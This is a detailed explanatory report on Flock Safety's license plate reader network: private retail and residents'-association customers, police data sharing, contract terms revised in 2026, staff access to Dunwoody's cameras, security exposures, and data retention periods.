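Flock had more than 1,000 business customers in June 2025, according to *Flock Launches First-Ever Business Network to Strengthen Private Sector Security Collaboration* (Flock Safety, 2025). They included four of the top ten US retailers, seven of the ten largest shopping malls and ten of the 40 largest health systems. Flock didn't name them in the announcement, but *Home Depot and Lowe's Share Data From Hundreds of AI Cameras* (Koebler, 2025) lists Lowe's, Home Depot, FedEx and Simon Property, the country's biggest mall owner.

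The digital rights group Fight for the Future reports in *New Scorecard* (2026) that nine of the ten big retailers it surveyed use license plate readers: Target, Walmart, Costco, CVS, Home Depot, Lowe's, Ulta, Meijer and Kroger. Not all of these are Flock customers. Nearly all the retailers gave partial answers or ignored the group's questions.

The number of residents' associations that use Flock is less certain. The Intercept counted more than 200 when Flock was worth $3.5 billion, according to a summary by the National Criminal Justice Association. Flock is now worth more than twice that, so the count is probably far too low. Flock Safety (2025) told community leaders in a webinar that neighbours without an association can form a company to lease the cameras. Schools and places of worship are also customers.

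Private cameras aren't always on private land. In June 2025 Fort Worth's council gave Flock a 20-year licence to put non-police cameras on public rights of way, according to the Fort Worth Star-Telegram's *Fort Worth approves license-plate-reader cameras at public rights of way*. A Flock camera beside a road there may therefore not be the city's.

### What a private customer can search

#### Its own cameras

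Private customers can search their own plate reads with some of the tools police use. Flock Safety's *The Flock Business Network* (2025) gives the example of shop staff who see thieves drive off in a large, light-coloured SUV with a Cowboys sticker but don't get the plate number. A security employee types the description into FreeForm, finds the car and its plate, runs a plate search and adds the plate to the shop's own hotlist.

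#### Police records and alerts

Private customers "never have access to law enforcement data", Langley wrote in Flock Safety's June 2025 statement on sharing. Flock Safety's *Data Privacy and Access* (2019) says the company also keeps data covered by the FBI's criminal justice security rules separate from private accounts. If a stolen car drives into an estate that has connected its cameras to the local police, the police get the alert.

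A shop can still get alerts from a list it made itself. Koebler quotes a Reddit user who claimed to work in theft prevention at Lowe's and said it was fun to get a phone alert when a flagged plate entered the car park. The post is anonymous, but it is consistent with what Flock sells. It isn't evidence that Lowe's sees police hotlists.

#### Other private customers' cameras

Since August 2024 businesses have been able to find out whether they are looking for the same car. Flock Safety's *Plate Matching* (2024) describes how:

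1. Business A sees a theft, puts the car's plate on its own hotlist and opts in to matching.
2. Business B later does the same with the same plate.
3. Flock emails each business the other's contact details.

Matching puts two security teams in touch without letting either search the other's cameras. The Business Network, announced in June 2025, gives security teams more information. In Flock's example, the security employee who enters the SUV's plate sees that other nearby retailers have already flagged it, and can open a page of the vehicle's activity.

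Flock says groups of businesses in the same industry share "limited license plate detection data", but doesn't explain the limits. "Detection data" normally means records of where cameras detected a car, and the finished case file in the example includes detection histories and activity across stores. A shop may therefore be able to learn when someone visited a competitor. Flock's sign-up page, *Your best defense against repeat offenders is each other*, invites businesses to apply for early access, so the network may still be small.

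The network could help against gangs like the one in Flock's example, which returns boxes of broken televisions for refunds in several states, but it could also spread mistakes. The shop in the example found its suspect by searching for a type of SUV, a colour and a sticker for a popular football team. If FreeForm returns the wrong SUV, other shops will see an innocent customer's plate flagged for theft. No police officer or court has to approve the flag, and Flock's description includes no way for the car's owner to learn of it or object.

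Retailers can also send license plate data from Flock directly to case files in ThinkLP, a program used by security teams covering more than 200,000 locations. Flock's automatic deletion presumably doesn't apply to those files.

### A residents' association and its neighbours' cars

An association normally gives a few people access. The Town of Zionsville, Indiana, tells residents that an association's camera administrator can see only the association's own cameras. Flock Safety's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives associations a sample email promising residents that only "limited members of the board" can see the footage.

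Those board members can look up a neighbour's car, which BGR's article left unclear. The record would show when the neighbour passed the gate, and perhaps who visited. Flock's answer to this concern is the Safelist, a list of residents' plates. It works in two ways:

- The software marks a listed car as "resident" in the association's records, so the board can separate residents from visitors.
- A resident can ask to have the car removed from the records altogether.

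Suppose a burglar breaks into a house on an estate with one entrance, where the camera makes 1,500 plate reads a day and four in five are of residents' cars. Leaving out the cars marked as residents' cuts the day's reads to 300. If the owners were out for three hours, and visitors come and go evenly through the day and night, about 40 of those reads are from the time they were away. A board member or a detective can look through 40 pictures in a few minutes.

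Marking alone gives residents little privacy, because a marked car is still searchable. Removal protects them much better. The camera has to read a plate before the software can recognise it as a resident's, so when Flock claims that the Safelist ensures "only non-residents' license plates are captured", it must mean that the system doesn't keep the resident's record. But removal can hinder investigations, because a burglar who lives on the estate can opt out too.

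The Safelist doesn't cover non-residents, such as cleaners, carers, delivery drivers and friends. They account for most of the records left after filtering, and they had no vote on the cameras. The Safelist also wouldn't stop a police camera on the road outside from recording a resident's car.

Residents also have to know about the cameras before they can opt out. In Lakeway, Texas, the police chief and the Rough Hollow residents' association agreed to give police access to the association's cameras, and residents found out only when the mayor told them. By then the system had sent police more than a dozen notifications, according to the National Criminal Justice Association's summary. In Atlanta, neighbours didn't learn about their cameras for a year.

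### How police get access

Police can't search a private customer's cameras by default. Flock Safety's *Who Really Has Access to Your Flock Data?* (2026) promises that no agency has access unless the customer grants it. Sharing works like this:

1. The police agency signs a contract or a memorandum of understanding with Flock.
2. The private customer opens its cameras to that agency through one-to-one sharing. Flock told Koebler that businesses have no statewide or national option.
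3. The customer can also switch on hotlist alerts for the police.
4. Officers can then search the customer's plate reads along with their own.

A customer can also give police temporary access. A Flock factsheet published by Westfield, Indiana, mentions 24 or 48 hours of access after a crime, which Flock Safety grants on the customer's behalf with their written permission. This seems better for a customer who wants to help with a burglary investigation but has no reason to let police search records of every visitor's car all year.

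Flock has offered police images from private customers' cameras since at least 2021. That year, Pasadena Hills, Missouri, leased five cameras for $12,500 a year under a contract that also covered images and notifications from "schools, neighborhood homeowners associations, businesses, and individual users" who chose to share them, according to the City of Pasadena Hills' *Ordinance No. 970* (2021). A town with only five cameras could easily get more plate reads from private customers' cameras than from its own. The contract's term for these customers, "Non-Agency End User", still appears in an agreement that Fort Bend County (2025), Texas, signed in June 2025.

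#### Can the customer take access back?

Flock promises that customers can revoke access at any time and that police can't re-share the data without permission. An undated blank agreement on the Tulsa police website, Flock Safety's *Licensor Data Sharing Memorandum of Understanding*, gives camera owners less control. A camera owner who signs it must give 30 days' notice to end it. Police agencies may pass the data to other agencies or emergency services "for any emergency purpose", and Flock gets a perpetual licence to use the data to provide its services.

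These terms may not directly contradict the promise, because signing the agreement could count as permission. The agreement allows cameras to view streets, car parks and the public areas of shops, but private property only where the public can already see it. It covers audio and video as well as images, so Flock may have written it for owners who connect ordinary security cameras, not for every shop with a plate reader. Whether an owner can withdraw immediately may therefore depend on which document applies.

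### Lowe's and Home Depot

The best evidence on retailers comes from the sheriff's office in Johnson County, Texas, which ran the 2025 search for a woman who had had an abortion. EFF obtained a 173-page list of the camera networks the office could search, and Koebler reported its contents in August 2025. The two hardware chains had made different choices:

| | Lowe's | Home Depot |
|---|---|---|
| Stores open to the sheriff | 173 | Dozens |
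| Where they are | Around the US | Texas only |
| Police hotlist checks | Off | On |
| Gunshot sensors connected | None reported | At several stores |

The sheriff could search the plate reads of Lowe's customers in Danville, Illinois, and Rochester Hills, Michigan, but wouldn't get an alert if a wanted car parked there. The sheriff would get alerts for wanted cars at Home Depot, but only in Texas.

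Home Depot's geographical limit is the more sensible policy, because a Texas sheriff will rarely need to know who shops in Michigan. The Lowe's records also make the phrase "one-to-one" less reassuring, because a national chain can share data from hundreds of car parks with the same agency. Flock told Koebler that companies' security teams sometimes work with police regionally, but that doesn't explain why a Texas sheriff had access to data from Michigan.

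A council in Illinois could take its police cameras off national lookup to stop Texas officers from searching them, while the Lowe's in the same town kept sharing its camera data with those officers. Illinois restricts out-of-state searches about abortion and immigration, but it is unclear whether Flock's filter for those searches also covers a store's cameras.

#### Federal agents

Home Depot says on its website that it does not share camera data with federal law enforcement, Jalopnik notes, and a spokesperson told Koebler that "ICE has no access to Flock data". Like Flock's own denial, these statements leave out the searches that local officers have run for ICE. Immigration agents have carried out several well-known raids near the two chains' stores. Koebler reports no evidence that plate reads played a part, and Home Depot says it isn't told about raids in advance.

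Investors in both companies have submitted proposals asking each chain to report on how it assesses the privacy risks of sharing customers' data, including plate reader images. The American Prospect (2026) took the boards' responses to mean that executives want to hide how, and whether, they protect customers.

#### Connecticut

Police can get access to a shop's cameras by asking. The car site Wheelfront reports that police in Waterford, Connecticut, sent the local Lowe's a written request in 2024 and received an ongoing feed. Police in Berlin, in the same state, said they had used both chains' cameras statewide. Wheelfront is summarising the newspaper CT Insider, so this is second-hand, but it is specific and consistent with the Texas records.

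In May 2026 Connecticut's Democratic legislative leaders wrote to the chief executives of Lowe's and Home Depot to ask how the companies collect, store and share plate data. The state had just passed a law on plate readers, but it regulates use by state and local government, according to the Connecticut Senate Democrats' *CT Senate & House Leaders Press Lowe's, Home Depot on License Plate Readers* (2026). The law apparently didn't require the companies to answer the leaders' questions.

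Public records laws generally don't apply to private companies. EFF learned about the Lowe's cameras through a records request to a sheriff, and could not have used the same kind of request to get records from Lowe's. If nobody requests a police department's records, the shops that share data with it may never be counted.

### Which of the new rules reach private customers

Flock's August 2026 changes were mainly for police. On 1 September the company explained what they meant for everyone else, in Flock Safety's *What Flock's Privacy and Security Updates Mean for Private Sector Customers* (2026):

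| Change | Does it apply to private customers? |
|---|---|
| Multi-factor login (a second proof of identity besides the password) | Yes, required |
| Audit Assistance, which flags unusual searches | No, police only |
| Lockout in response to unusual activity | No, police only |
| A case code for every search | No, police only |
| Seven-day default retention | No, new police customers only |
| Filtering of searches by offence | Promised for "later this year" |

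The police rules still protect private customers' data to some extent, because they apply when officers search a shop's cameras, but they don't cover searches by the shop's own staff. Flock logs all access, so a guard who looks up a former girlfriend's car leaves a record, but the company doesn't require the software that might flag the search. Stalking by police is the best-documented abuse of plate readers, and there is no obvious reason why guards and board members wouldn't do the same. They have far fewer cameras to search, which limits the harm, though one camera may be enough for an abusive former partner who lives on the same estate.

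It is unclear whether Flock had delivered the offence filter to private customers by early December 2026. Until it arrives, a shop that shares with a police department can't limit that department to particular offences.

### What California asks of private operators

California's plate reader law, Senate Bill 34 (SB 34), covers private operators as well as police. Its definition of a "person" includes companies and associations, so it can apply to a supermarket or a residents' association. Flock Safety's *California SB34* (2026) sets out the duties. An operator must keep the data reasonably secure, record when and why anyone looks at it, and publish a policy, which must be easy to find on its website if it has one. The policy has to cover:

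- what the operator uses the system for
- which staff and contractors can use it, and their training
- how the operator monitors security and compliance
- the rules for selling, sharing or transferring the data
- who is responsible for the system
- how the operator keeps the data accurate and corrects errors
- how long it keeps the data and how it decides when to destroy it

The duty to record a purpose goes further than Flock's rules, which don't require a case code from private customers. The law doesn't require a sign at the entrance, though Flock notes that some lawyers think California's general privacy law requires or recommends one.

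In February 2026 a state appeal court held in *Bartholomew v. Parking Concepts* that collecting and using plate data without the required policy is itself a harm. A driver had sued a car park operator that had allegedly collected plates without publishing a policy, and the trial court had dismissed the claim, partly because he had not shown that this harmed him. The appeal court later clarified that it had not decided what happens when a policy exists but lacks a required part, and a later decision limited the ruling further.

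Flock Safety's *SB34*, an addendum to its terms, offers a sample policy but leaves the customer operating the cameras responsible for compliance. The sample lists police detectives and patrol officers as the only people who can search the data. If an association whose board members also had logins published the sample unchanged, it would be making a false statement about who can look up its residents.

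SB 34 mostly requires private operators to disclose their practices. A shop must publish its rules for sharing data, but it can apparently choose what those rules are. The law's ban on sharing data outside the state's own agencies applies to public agencies. According to Monterey County Weekly (2026), a bill to tighten the state's rules on plate readers failed in 2026, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a similar one in 2025.

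### The Ring link that never launched

In October 2025 Flock and Ring, Amazon's doorbell camera company, announced a plan to connect their systems. Police using FlockOS or Nova could have sent a Community Request, which asks Ring owners near an incident for video. Officers would have had to give the incident's place and time, according to Engadget's *Ring calls off partnership with police surveillance provider Flock Safety*. Each owner could then have sent a video or ignored the request.

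The following February, Ring ran a Super Bowl advert about finding a lost dog with its cameras, and many viewers saw a system that could look for people just as easily. The technology in the advert was Ring's, not Flock's, as Fortune (2026) reported, so BGR is wrong to describe it as a joint promotion. But the companies' planned link was already public, and the anger at the advert spread to Flock.

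The companies cancelled the plan on 12 February 2026. Ring (2026) said the work would have taken "significantly more time and resources than anticipated". This may be true, but the timing suggests the backlash mattered more. Both companies say the link never launched and that no Ring customer's video went to Flock.

The cancellation changed little for Ring owners. Privacy Guides' *Amazon Cancels Ring Partnership with Flock* (2026) reports that Community Requests continue through Axon, Flock's competitor. Ring says that after the Brown University shooting, seven neighbours answered a request with 168 videos, one of which led police to a key witness and helped them identify the suspect's car. Flock's cameras then supplied the plate number, so both systems had already helped in the same case without being linked.

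The Ring plan was also narrower than what Lowe's was already doing, because Ring owners would have decided on each request, while Lowe's customers have no say in who searches the plate reads from its car parks.

Footage from household cameras can still reach police through Flock in some places. The Town of Duck's *Flock Safety Home Camera Program* invites residents of the North Carolina town to register their security cameras so that emergency services can use the footage, live or afterwards. A resident who agrees to live access gives police more access than a Ring owner who answers a single request.

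## Who owns the data, and what Flock itself can do with it

Flock tells customers that they own all the data their cameras collect. Its contracts mostly support this, but customers who sign them also give Flock a licence to use the data. That licence, more than ownership, determines what Flock can do with the data. Flock revised its standard terms twice in 2026.

### What the contract lets Flock do

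In May 2024 the city council of Everett, Washington, approved a one-year contract with Flock for $225,000. In it, Flock Safety (2024) defines footage as the images, video, audio and other data that the devices capture. Flock Safety's *Master Services Agreement*, a standard contract from March 2025, has the same definition and sets out the company's rights in detail. It relies on these terms:

| Term | Meaning in the contract |
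|---|---|
| Customer data | What the customer provides through Flock's services, including all footage |
| Anonymised data | Customer data permanently stripped of identifying details, so that nobody can identify a person "directly or indirectly" |
| Permitted purpose | Any "legitimate public safety and/or business purpose", including investigations and preventing crime or commercial harm |

The March 2025 agreement also has a narrower definition of the permitted purpose on its opening page, limited to crime, investigations and evidence for law enforcement. A council member who stopped reading there would think the system was only for police work. Both definitions restrict what the customer does with the system. Flock's own rights come from separate clauses:

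- Flock may use customer data as necessary to provide its services to that customer, for example to store a plate read and compare it with a hotlist. The customer can't revoke this licence. Flock "does not own and shall not sell" the data.
- Flock may use and distribute anonymised data forever, including to train machine-learning software and develop other products. It promises not to sell this data either.
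- If a customer asks Flock to connect another company's software, Flock may pass data to that company, which may keep it for longer than Flock would.

The definition of anonymised data seems to be standard, since it also appears in Flock Safety's *End-User License Agreement (Insight Omnia Co-Op)* (2025) and in a Docusign-stamped agreement from Flock Safety (2026).

That definition is hard to meet. If Flock removes the plate, time and place from a photograph, a neighbour might still recognise the car by its dents and bumper stickers. Training software to read plates also requires pictures of plates, so at least some training images presumably still show them. In its plate reader policy of November 2025, Flock says it strips "all metadata and identifying information" from the images it uses for training, and that it uses less than 1% of all images this way. One percent of 20 billion monthly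 plate reads is 200 million, so even a small fraction of that would be a large collection.

### Disclosure on a "good faith belief"

Under the March 2025 agreement, Flock can also give footage to police, government officials or "third parties" without asking the customer. It may do so if the law requires it, or if Flock has a "good faith belief" that disclosure is reasonably necessary for purposes such as complying with a legal process, enforcing the contract, dealing with fraud or security problems, or responding to emergencies.

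A good faith belief must be honest, but it can be mistaken. If police in another state phoned Flock at night about a kidnapped child, and Flock couldn't reach the town that leases the cameras, Flock could release the plate reads and explain later. Most people would probably want it to. But the clause would also protect Flock if the caller had exaggerated the emergency, or if the town had deliberately refused to share data with that agency.

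A separate confidentiality clause in the contract requires Flock to give the customer reasonable notice before disclosing confidential information under a court or government order. The good-faith clause, which applies only while the footage is within its retention period, does not require notice, so a town might never learn of a disclosure.

### How the terms changed in 2026

According to van Pelt's *Flock is altering the deal. Pray it does not alter it further*, a Flock contract usually consists of several documents, including an order form and a master agreement. If the order form refers to the terms on Flock's website, the customer's terms can change when Flock updates the website. Flock posted new versions of the terms in December 2025, February 2026 and August 2026. In the table, the earlier terms on training and disclosure come from the March 2025 agreement, and those on disputes,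 liability and funding come from the December 2025 version.

| Subject | Before February 2026 | February 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selling customer data | Flock promises not to | Promise deleted | Promise restored |
| Flock's licence | To provide the service | Adds a "perpetual" right to "support and improve" products | No change announced |
| Data for training software | Anonymised data | Any customer data | No change announced |
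| Disclosure in an emergency | On a "good faith belief" | At a government agency's request, if someone is in imminent danger | The customer decides |
| Disputes | Law and courts of the customer's state | Georgia law and binding arbitration | No change announced |
| Flock's liability | Capped at a year's fees, except for gross negligence or wilful misconduct | Exceptions deleted | No change announced |
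| Ending the contract for lack of funds | Allowed with 30 days' notice | Not for "discretionary budget decisions" | Restriction removed |

#### The missing promise not to sell

Stanley, writing for the ACLU, pointed out that the February terms no longer contained the promise not to sell customer data. Flock responded to critics in *Flock Provides Terms & Conditions Update to Make Definitions Simpler* (2026), saying that it had cut the sentence because it was redundant and that it "cannot and does not sell Customer Data".

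Flock has a reasonable case on the wording. The February licence, as quoted in *The Deal has been Altered Further* (van Pelt, 2026), let Flock "use and disclose" customer data to provide its services, but only "use" it to improve products. Selling plate reads to a data broker would be hard to justify under either permission, so van Pelt's conclusion that Flock could use the data "for anything it wants" goes too far.

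Even so, a city is better off with an explicit promise than with an argument about what a licence implies. Flock also gained nothing by deleting the sentence if it really was redundant. The company put the promise back in August "so there is no ambiguity", its chief legal officer wrote in *Building on Trust* (Haley, 2026). Haley added that Flock "has never sold Customer Data".

#### The perpetual licence

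The change to training probably matters more, because it gave Flock a new right. In the December terms, Flock promised to train on only a small fraction of images, strip them of identifying information and keep them separate. Van Pelt found that the February version dropped all three conditions. Flock's plate reader policy still contained similar promises when the company updated it in November 2025, but a company can change a policy more easily than a signed contract.

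Flock defends the word "perpetual" as normal in the software industry, because it has to keep improving its products after any one customer leaves. This argument has some merit. Flock can't easily remove a picture's influence from software trained on it, so the company needs a lasting right to use that software. But the licence covers the customer's data as well as the trained software. In practice, the perpetual right to the data matters mainly for copies that Flock keeps for development, since the system normally deletes ordinary footage on a schedule.

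Haley doesn't mention the perpetual licence in his summary of the August changes, so it has probably survived them.

#### Ownership, courts and money

The February terms improved one thing by putting footage back into Flock's definition of customer data. Flock had left it out in December, so the contract then no longer clearly gave customers ownership of their own footage.

Stanley objects that the terms also gave Flock the exclusive right to control the "method, timing, format, and medium" of access to the data. He cites a report on HaveIBeenFlocked that customers appear to get low-resolution copies without time stamps and other metadata, instead of the original footage. If that is right, a defence lawyer who asks the police for the original picture of a plate may get a worse copy than the one Flock has.

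After a serious leak, a city paying $225,000 a year, as Everett agreed to, could recover at most that amount under the February terms, even if Flock had been grossly negligent. Flock also agreed to carry $5 million of insurance against cyber incidents, but the cap would prevent any one city from recovering most of that money. Van Pelt, who is not a lawyer, thinks some states' laws may override the arbitration clause.

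Public contracts usually let a council leave if it doesn't budget money for the next year. Flock's February wording restricted this right and could have made it nearly useless, because almost any decision not to fund cameras is discretionary. Flock removed the restriction in August, and Haley wrote that councils keep the discretion to make their own funding decisions.

#### Who gets the August terms

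The August version has some improvements. Flock now accepts that it is on its face a breach of contract to share customer data in a way that neither the contract nor the customer allows. The company also gave up its right to disclose data in an emergency at an agency's request. Haley hopes such a situation "will never arise", which suggests that Flock had rarely or never used the right.

Some duties moved to customers, who must guarantee that they have the right to give Flock the data and that they will put up any signs or obtain any consent the law requires. A residents' association may not realise it has promised this.

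The new terms apply only to customers whose contracts refer to the online version. A town with a fixed agreement like the one from March 2025 keeps the old promise not to sell and good-faith clause. A resident who wants to know what Flock can do with a town's records therefore has to ask for the contract.

### Flock staff and the Dunwoody cameras

Dunwoody, a suburb of Atlanta, was one of Flock's early customers. In April 2026 a resident, Jason Hunyar, published access logs he had obtained through public records requests. *Why Are Flock Employees Watching Our Children?* (Hunyar, 2026) describes Flock sales staff opening cameras in places such as playgrounds, fitness studios and private pools.

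Some of the cameras belonged to the Marcus Jewish Community Center of Atlanta, which shares them with Dunwoody's police. According to Atlanta Community Press Collective's *Dunwoody approves Flock contract after delays over security and privacy concerns* (2026), a Flock business development manager viewed gym and pool cameras on 23 July 2025. A Flock vice president viewed a camera labelled "Gymnastics" on 30 September. Mayor Lynn Deutsch asked why and learned that Flock staff had been using the city's network as part of a possible sale to another police agency.

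Flock confirmed the demonstrations but rejected Hunyar's account of them. A spokesperson told 404 Media that Dunwoody had authorised selected employees to show new products, that some engineers could also, with permission, access accounts to fix problems, and that "no one is spying on children in parks". 404 Media's *City Learns Flock Accessed Cameras in Children's Gymnastics Room* also quotes Flock's complaint that people online were calling its employees predators.

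The logs partly support Flock on this point. They record who opened which camera and when, but not why, and a sales demonstration is a plausible reason for a business development manager to open one. It is still a poor reason to look into a children's gymnastics room. Langley apologised to the community centre and acknowledged "poor judgment". Flock stopped using Dunwoody for demonstrations and said it would train staff to hold them in more public places, such as shop car parks.

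#### Whose permission?

Flock's main defence is that it had "the city's explicit permission", but the cameras belonged to the community centre, which had shared them with the police. Dunwoody's system listed the centre's network as "DO NOT SHARE", although Hunyar had found in January that police had opened it to outside agencies. Deutsch was "concerned and perplexed" by the demonstrations, so the permission evidently came from someone else in the city government.

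Under the standard licence in the March 2025 agreement, Flock could use customer data to provide services to that customer. A sales pitch to another town's police is not a service to Dunwoody, so Flock needed the separate demonstration agreement, and the community centre should have had a say in it.

Flock Safety promised on its website that "nobody from Flock Safety is accessing or monitoring your footage", but the company says in its plate reader policy that designated engineers and other staff can access system data for customer support. Some staff access is normal for a company that runs software on its own servers, and Flock would have been wiser to disclose it on the website too.

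#### What the accounts could do

A February 2026 list of Dunwoody's users shows six of the Flock employees with owner-level access, the same as a police administrator's, according to HaveIBeenFlocked. They could control searches, cameras and users as well as watch video. In other departments' audit logs, their searches looked like those of Dunwoody police, so an administrator checking one of those logs would not have known that a Flock employee had searched that department's cameras.

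In August, Hunyar (2026) also claimed in *Flock VP Watched Recordings From A Playground Camera 38 Times* that Flock had removed several employees from the city's user logs, so that they appeared never to have had access. Hunyar campaigns against the contract, and Flock may have an ordinary explanation, such as deleting accounts its staff no longer needed. But a city should be able to delete an account without losing the record that it existed.

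#### Other cities

Flock gave inconsistent answers about whether this happened only in Dunwoody. In April a spokesperson told Atlanta Community Press Collective that Dunwoody was "one of several cities in our demo partner program". Haley later said that it was the only city partner whose feeds Flock staff could open. In November 2026 he withdrew that statement and acknowledged to West Virginia legislators that there were others, according to the Charleston Gazette-Mail. He did not name them.

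Legislators also asked about records of a user account that a Flock employee had created in Dunwoody in September 2025, with multi-factor login and search auditing switched off. Haley declined to speculate about why. That was fair on the spot, but Flock can find out why its own employee did this. The company should also name the other cities, since their residents can't request the logs until they know which cities to ask.

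#### A different contract for Dunwoody

Dunwoody kept Flock as a vendor. On 13 April, after putting off the decision twice, the city council unanimously approved a one-year, $15,000 contract for Flock's emergency call software. Thirteen of the 15 residents who spoke that evening opposed the company.

Dunwoody did get better terms in its new master agreement, which bars Flock from training software on the city's data and requires it to tell the city about security breaches. Silva (2026), in *What to know about Flock Safety*, reports that Deutsch had asked the city's lawyers to rework the contract, partly because she was worried about how many agencies could use the network. Larger customers should be able to get these changes too, since a suburb with a $15,000 order got them.

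### The traffic data offered to Sheboygan

In April 2026 police in Sheboygan, Wisconsin, asked the city to cover its Flock cameras and end the contract because they no longer trusted the company. It later emerged that a Flock sales representative had contacted the city's engineering department and offered to sell it five years of traffic data.

This is surprising because Flock normally deletes plate reads after 30 days. It could have kept totals, such as the number of cars passing a camera each hour, after deleting the individual reads. It could also have bought the data elsewhere, or the offer may have been for a five-year subscription starting then.

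An hourly count of cars reveals almost nothing about any one driver, and traffic engineers have good uses for it. The problem is that Flock promised in the March 2025 agreement not to sell anonymised data, which would seem to include totals made from customers' plate reads. The statement that Flock has never sold "Customer Data" may not cover these totals, because the company can argue that a total is a new product and no longer the customer's data.

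Flock has written a similar distinction into at least one contract. A drone agreement with the City of Everett defines customer data to exclude anything Flock's services process or produce, and it gives Flock ownership of aggregated and anonymised data. Read literally, the exclusion could cover nearly everything, since all drone video passes through Flock's system. Flock probably meant something narrower, such as readings from its radar sensors. A city that wants to prevent Flock from selling traffic counts should have the contract state that totals made from its plate reads are customer data.

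### Feeds and logs left open

People outside Flock have also been able to see data without permission. In the largest known case, which 404 Media reported in December 2025, outsiders could watch live video from at least 60 Condor cameras, download 30 days of recordings and change camera settings. A 404 Media reporter confirmed the exposure by driving to Bakersfield, California, and watching himself on the live feed as he stood in front of the cameras.

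Flock said a misconfiguration had affected a limited number of devices and that it had fixed the problem. Sixty cameras are a tiny share of the network, but some were filming children.

In November 2025 a security researcher also found that anyone could read some of Flock's server logs without logging in. Flock fixed the problem in December. It was probably less serious than the open video, because server logs mostly contain technical details about how a system is running, though they can include information about users.

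Flock says it has never had a data breach, and a summary of its security work calls claims that it had been hacked "false and/or misleading". That may be defensible if a breach means breaking into the company's systems, since nobody had to break in to watch the Condor feeds. The distinction makes little difference to the people in the recordings. The denial predates the September 2026 report that hackers had extracted the software and stored images from a Flock camera.

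In 2025, researchers found weaknesses in the devices. Flock replied that an attacker would need physical access to a camera. That limits how many cameras one person could attack, but it is less reassuring for equipment on roadside poles. Flock told customers they didn't need to do anything, because the company owns and maintains the devices and would fix the flaws itself. Customers therefore depend on Flock to make the repairs and to tell them when it has.

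#### The Bishop Fox review

In February 2026 Flock announced that it had hired Bishop Fox, a security firm that attacks its clients' systems to find weaknesses. In *Holding Ourselves to the Highest Standard to Protect Community Data*, Castaldo (2026) described continuous testing of all Flock's hardware, software and cloud systems. Flock promised to communicate the results "transparently", according to Security Systems News' *Flock Safety engages Bishop Fox to bolster cybersecurity for public safety platform*.

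Flock announced test results on 24 September. The testers had found problems rated critical and high, usually the two most serious grades. Flock said it had fixed them and had the repairs independently verified. Serious findings are common when a firm tests this many products, and Flock deserves credit for putting them in the headline. The findings also show that outside researchers were right to worry about the system's security.

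## How long the records are kept

Flock's system automatically deletes most records at the end of a retention period. Flock Safety's evidence policy of January 2026 sets a standard period of 30 days from capture for all customer data, unless the customer's contract sets a different one. In August 2026 Flock shortened the standard period, but only for new police customers' plate reads.

| Data | Customer | Period | What sets it |
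|---|---|---|---|
| Plate reads | New police customers | 7 days | Flock's default since 13 August 2026 |
| Plate reads | Existing police customers | Usually 30 days | Contract |
| Plate reads | Private customers | 30 days unless the contract differs | Flock's default or contract |
| Plate reads | Public agencies in Washington State | At most 21 days, with exceptions | State law |
| Video | All | 30 days unless the contract differs | Flock's default or contract |
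| Audio clips | All | 30 days unless the contract differs | Flock's default or contract |
| Drone footage stored by Flock | All | 30 days unless the contract differs | Flock's default or contract |
| Drone footage stored by police | Police | Varies | Each department's policy |
| Audit logs | Public agencies in Washington State | Two years | State law |
| Audit logs | Everyone else | Undocumented | Flock's evidence policy gives no separate period |

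Flock Safety's March 2025 contract with the city of Monroe, Washington, is an example of its terms for an ordinary police customer. The order form sets a 30-day retention period for still images, video and audio.

The drone rows are the vaguest. Flock Safety advises police to state in their drone policies how long they and their "technology partners" will keep video, but it suggests no period, only that retention should meet the needs of building a case. Under Berkeley's draft rules, which are more specific, police "should" delete footage within 60 days if it has no value as evidence.

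The three-second and 50-second limits on audio that BGR reported describe how much sound the device records, not how long Flock stores a clip.

### What changed on 13 August 2026

Langley announced that Flock's recommended and default retention period for plate reads would fall from 30 days to seven. Existing customers would keep their "current, democratically approved retention periods", and every community could still choose its own. On 1 September Flock clarified that the new default applied only to new police customers and that private customers would keep their account terms.

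Flock's new one-week retention period applies only to plate reads from police departments that accept the new default or from existing customers that decide to switch. Some news reports made the change sound much larger. WHMI's *Flock Safety Instituting New Privacy Measures in Response to Backlash* reported that data would now stay on Flock's servers for only a week.

Calling the old retention periods "democratically approved" is also generous. Most Washington agencies used Flock's 30-day default, according to Flock Safety's *What Does Washington Senate Bill 6002 Mean for ALPR Use in Washington?* (2026). A council that approved a contract with "30 days" on the order form did vote for that period, but may never have discussed it.

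The new default doesn't mention video. A new police customer that accepts Flock's standard terms would therefore keep plate reads for seven days and video for 30. Flock says FreeForm finds people only in video, so a pedestrian would stay searchable more than four times as long as a driver.

Under the January policy, police can also ask Flock to keep records longer, for up to a year, if an elected official or governing body approves. The policy counts elected sheriffs as elected officials, so a sheriff can apparently approve his own request to keep plate reads for a year.

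### How many records each period leaves

Flock's cameras make about 20 billion plate reads a month. If every customer keeps them for 30 days, the system holds about 20 billion at any time. If they all kept them for seven days, it would hold about 4.7 billion (20 billion × 7/30).

The drop will be far smaller unless existing customers switch. If new police customers came to account for 5% of all plate reads and existing customers still kept theirs for 30 days, the system would hold 19 billion reads from existing customers and about 0.2 billion from new ones, a drop of only 4%.

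A commuter who passes four plate readers a day has 120 records on file under 30-day retention and 28 under seven-day retention. From the 28 records, an officer could still work out roughly where she lives and works, because she makes the same trip on most days, but could learn less about her weekly habits. Thirty days include at least four Tuesdays, so the officer could see that she goes to the same church hall every Tuesday evening. With only seven days of records, the officer would see one visit and couldn't tell whether it was a one-off.

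She gets the full benefit only if every camera owner on her route adopts the shorter period. If one town owns two of the four readers and keeps records for seven days, and another owns the other two and keeps records for 30 days, she leaves 14 + 60 = 74 records.

### What starts Evidence Mode

Detectives often work on a case for longer than a week. For these cases, Flock offers Evidence Mode, which Langley says lets them preserve specific plate reads for an active investigation in "cold storage", a term that usually means low-cost storage for rarely opened data. Customers who adopt the seven-day period get Evidence Mode at no cost.

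Flock has given different accounts of what triggers longer storage. In Langley's post, a detective picks out the records to keep. But the ACLU (2026) quotes a Flock statement announcing the same changes, in which the search itself is the trigger: "when a search is tied to a case number, that data is preserved". Fortune's *Flock Safety says it will totally be better* (2026) reports something in between, that Flock will allow longer storage when the data is evidence tied to a case number.

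Flock is making case codes compulsory for police searches. If a case number is enough to start Evidence Mode, nearly every police search will start it, and the exception could undo much of the seven-day rule.

The ACLU thinks Evidence Mode may be a good change if it keeps only results that police judge to be possible evidence in a specific case. But it warns that if Evidence Mode keeps all the data a search covers, Flock could end up storing everything indefinitely. The Johnson County search alone covered nearly 14 billion plate reads. Flock is unlikely to intend to keep everything, if only because the storage would be expensive.

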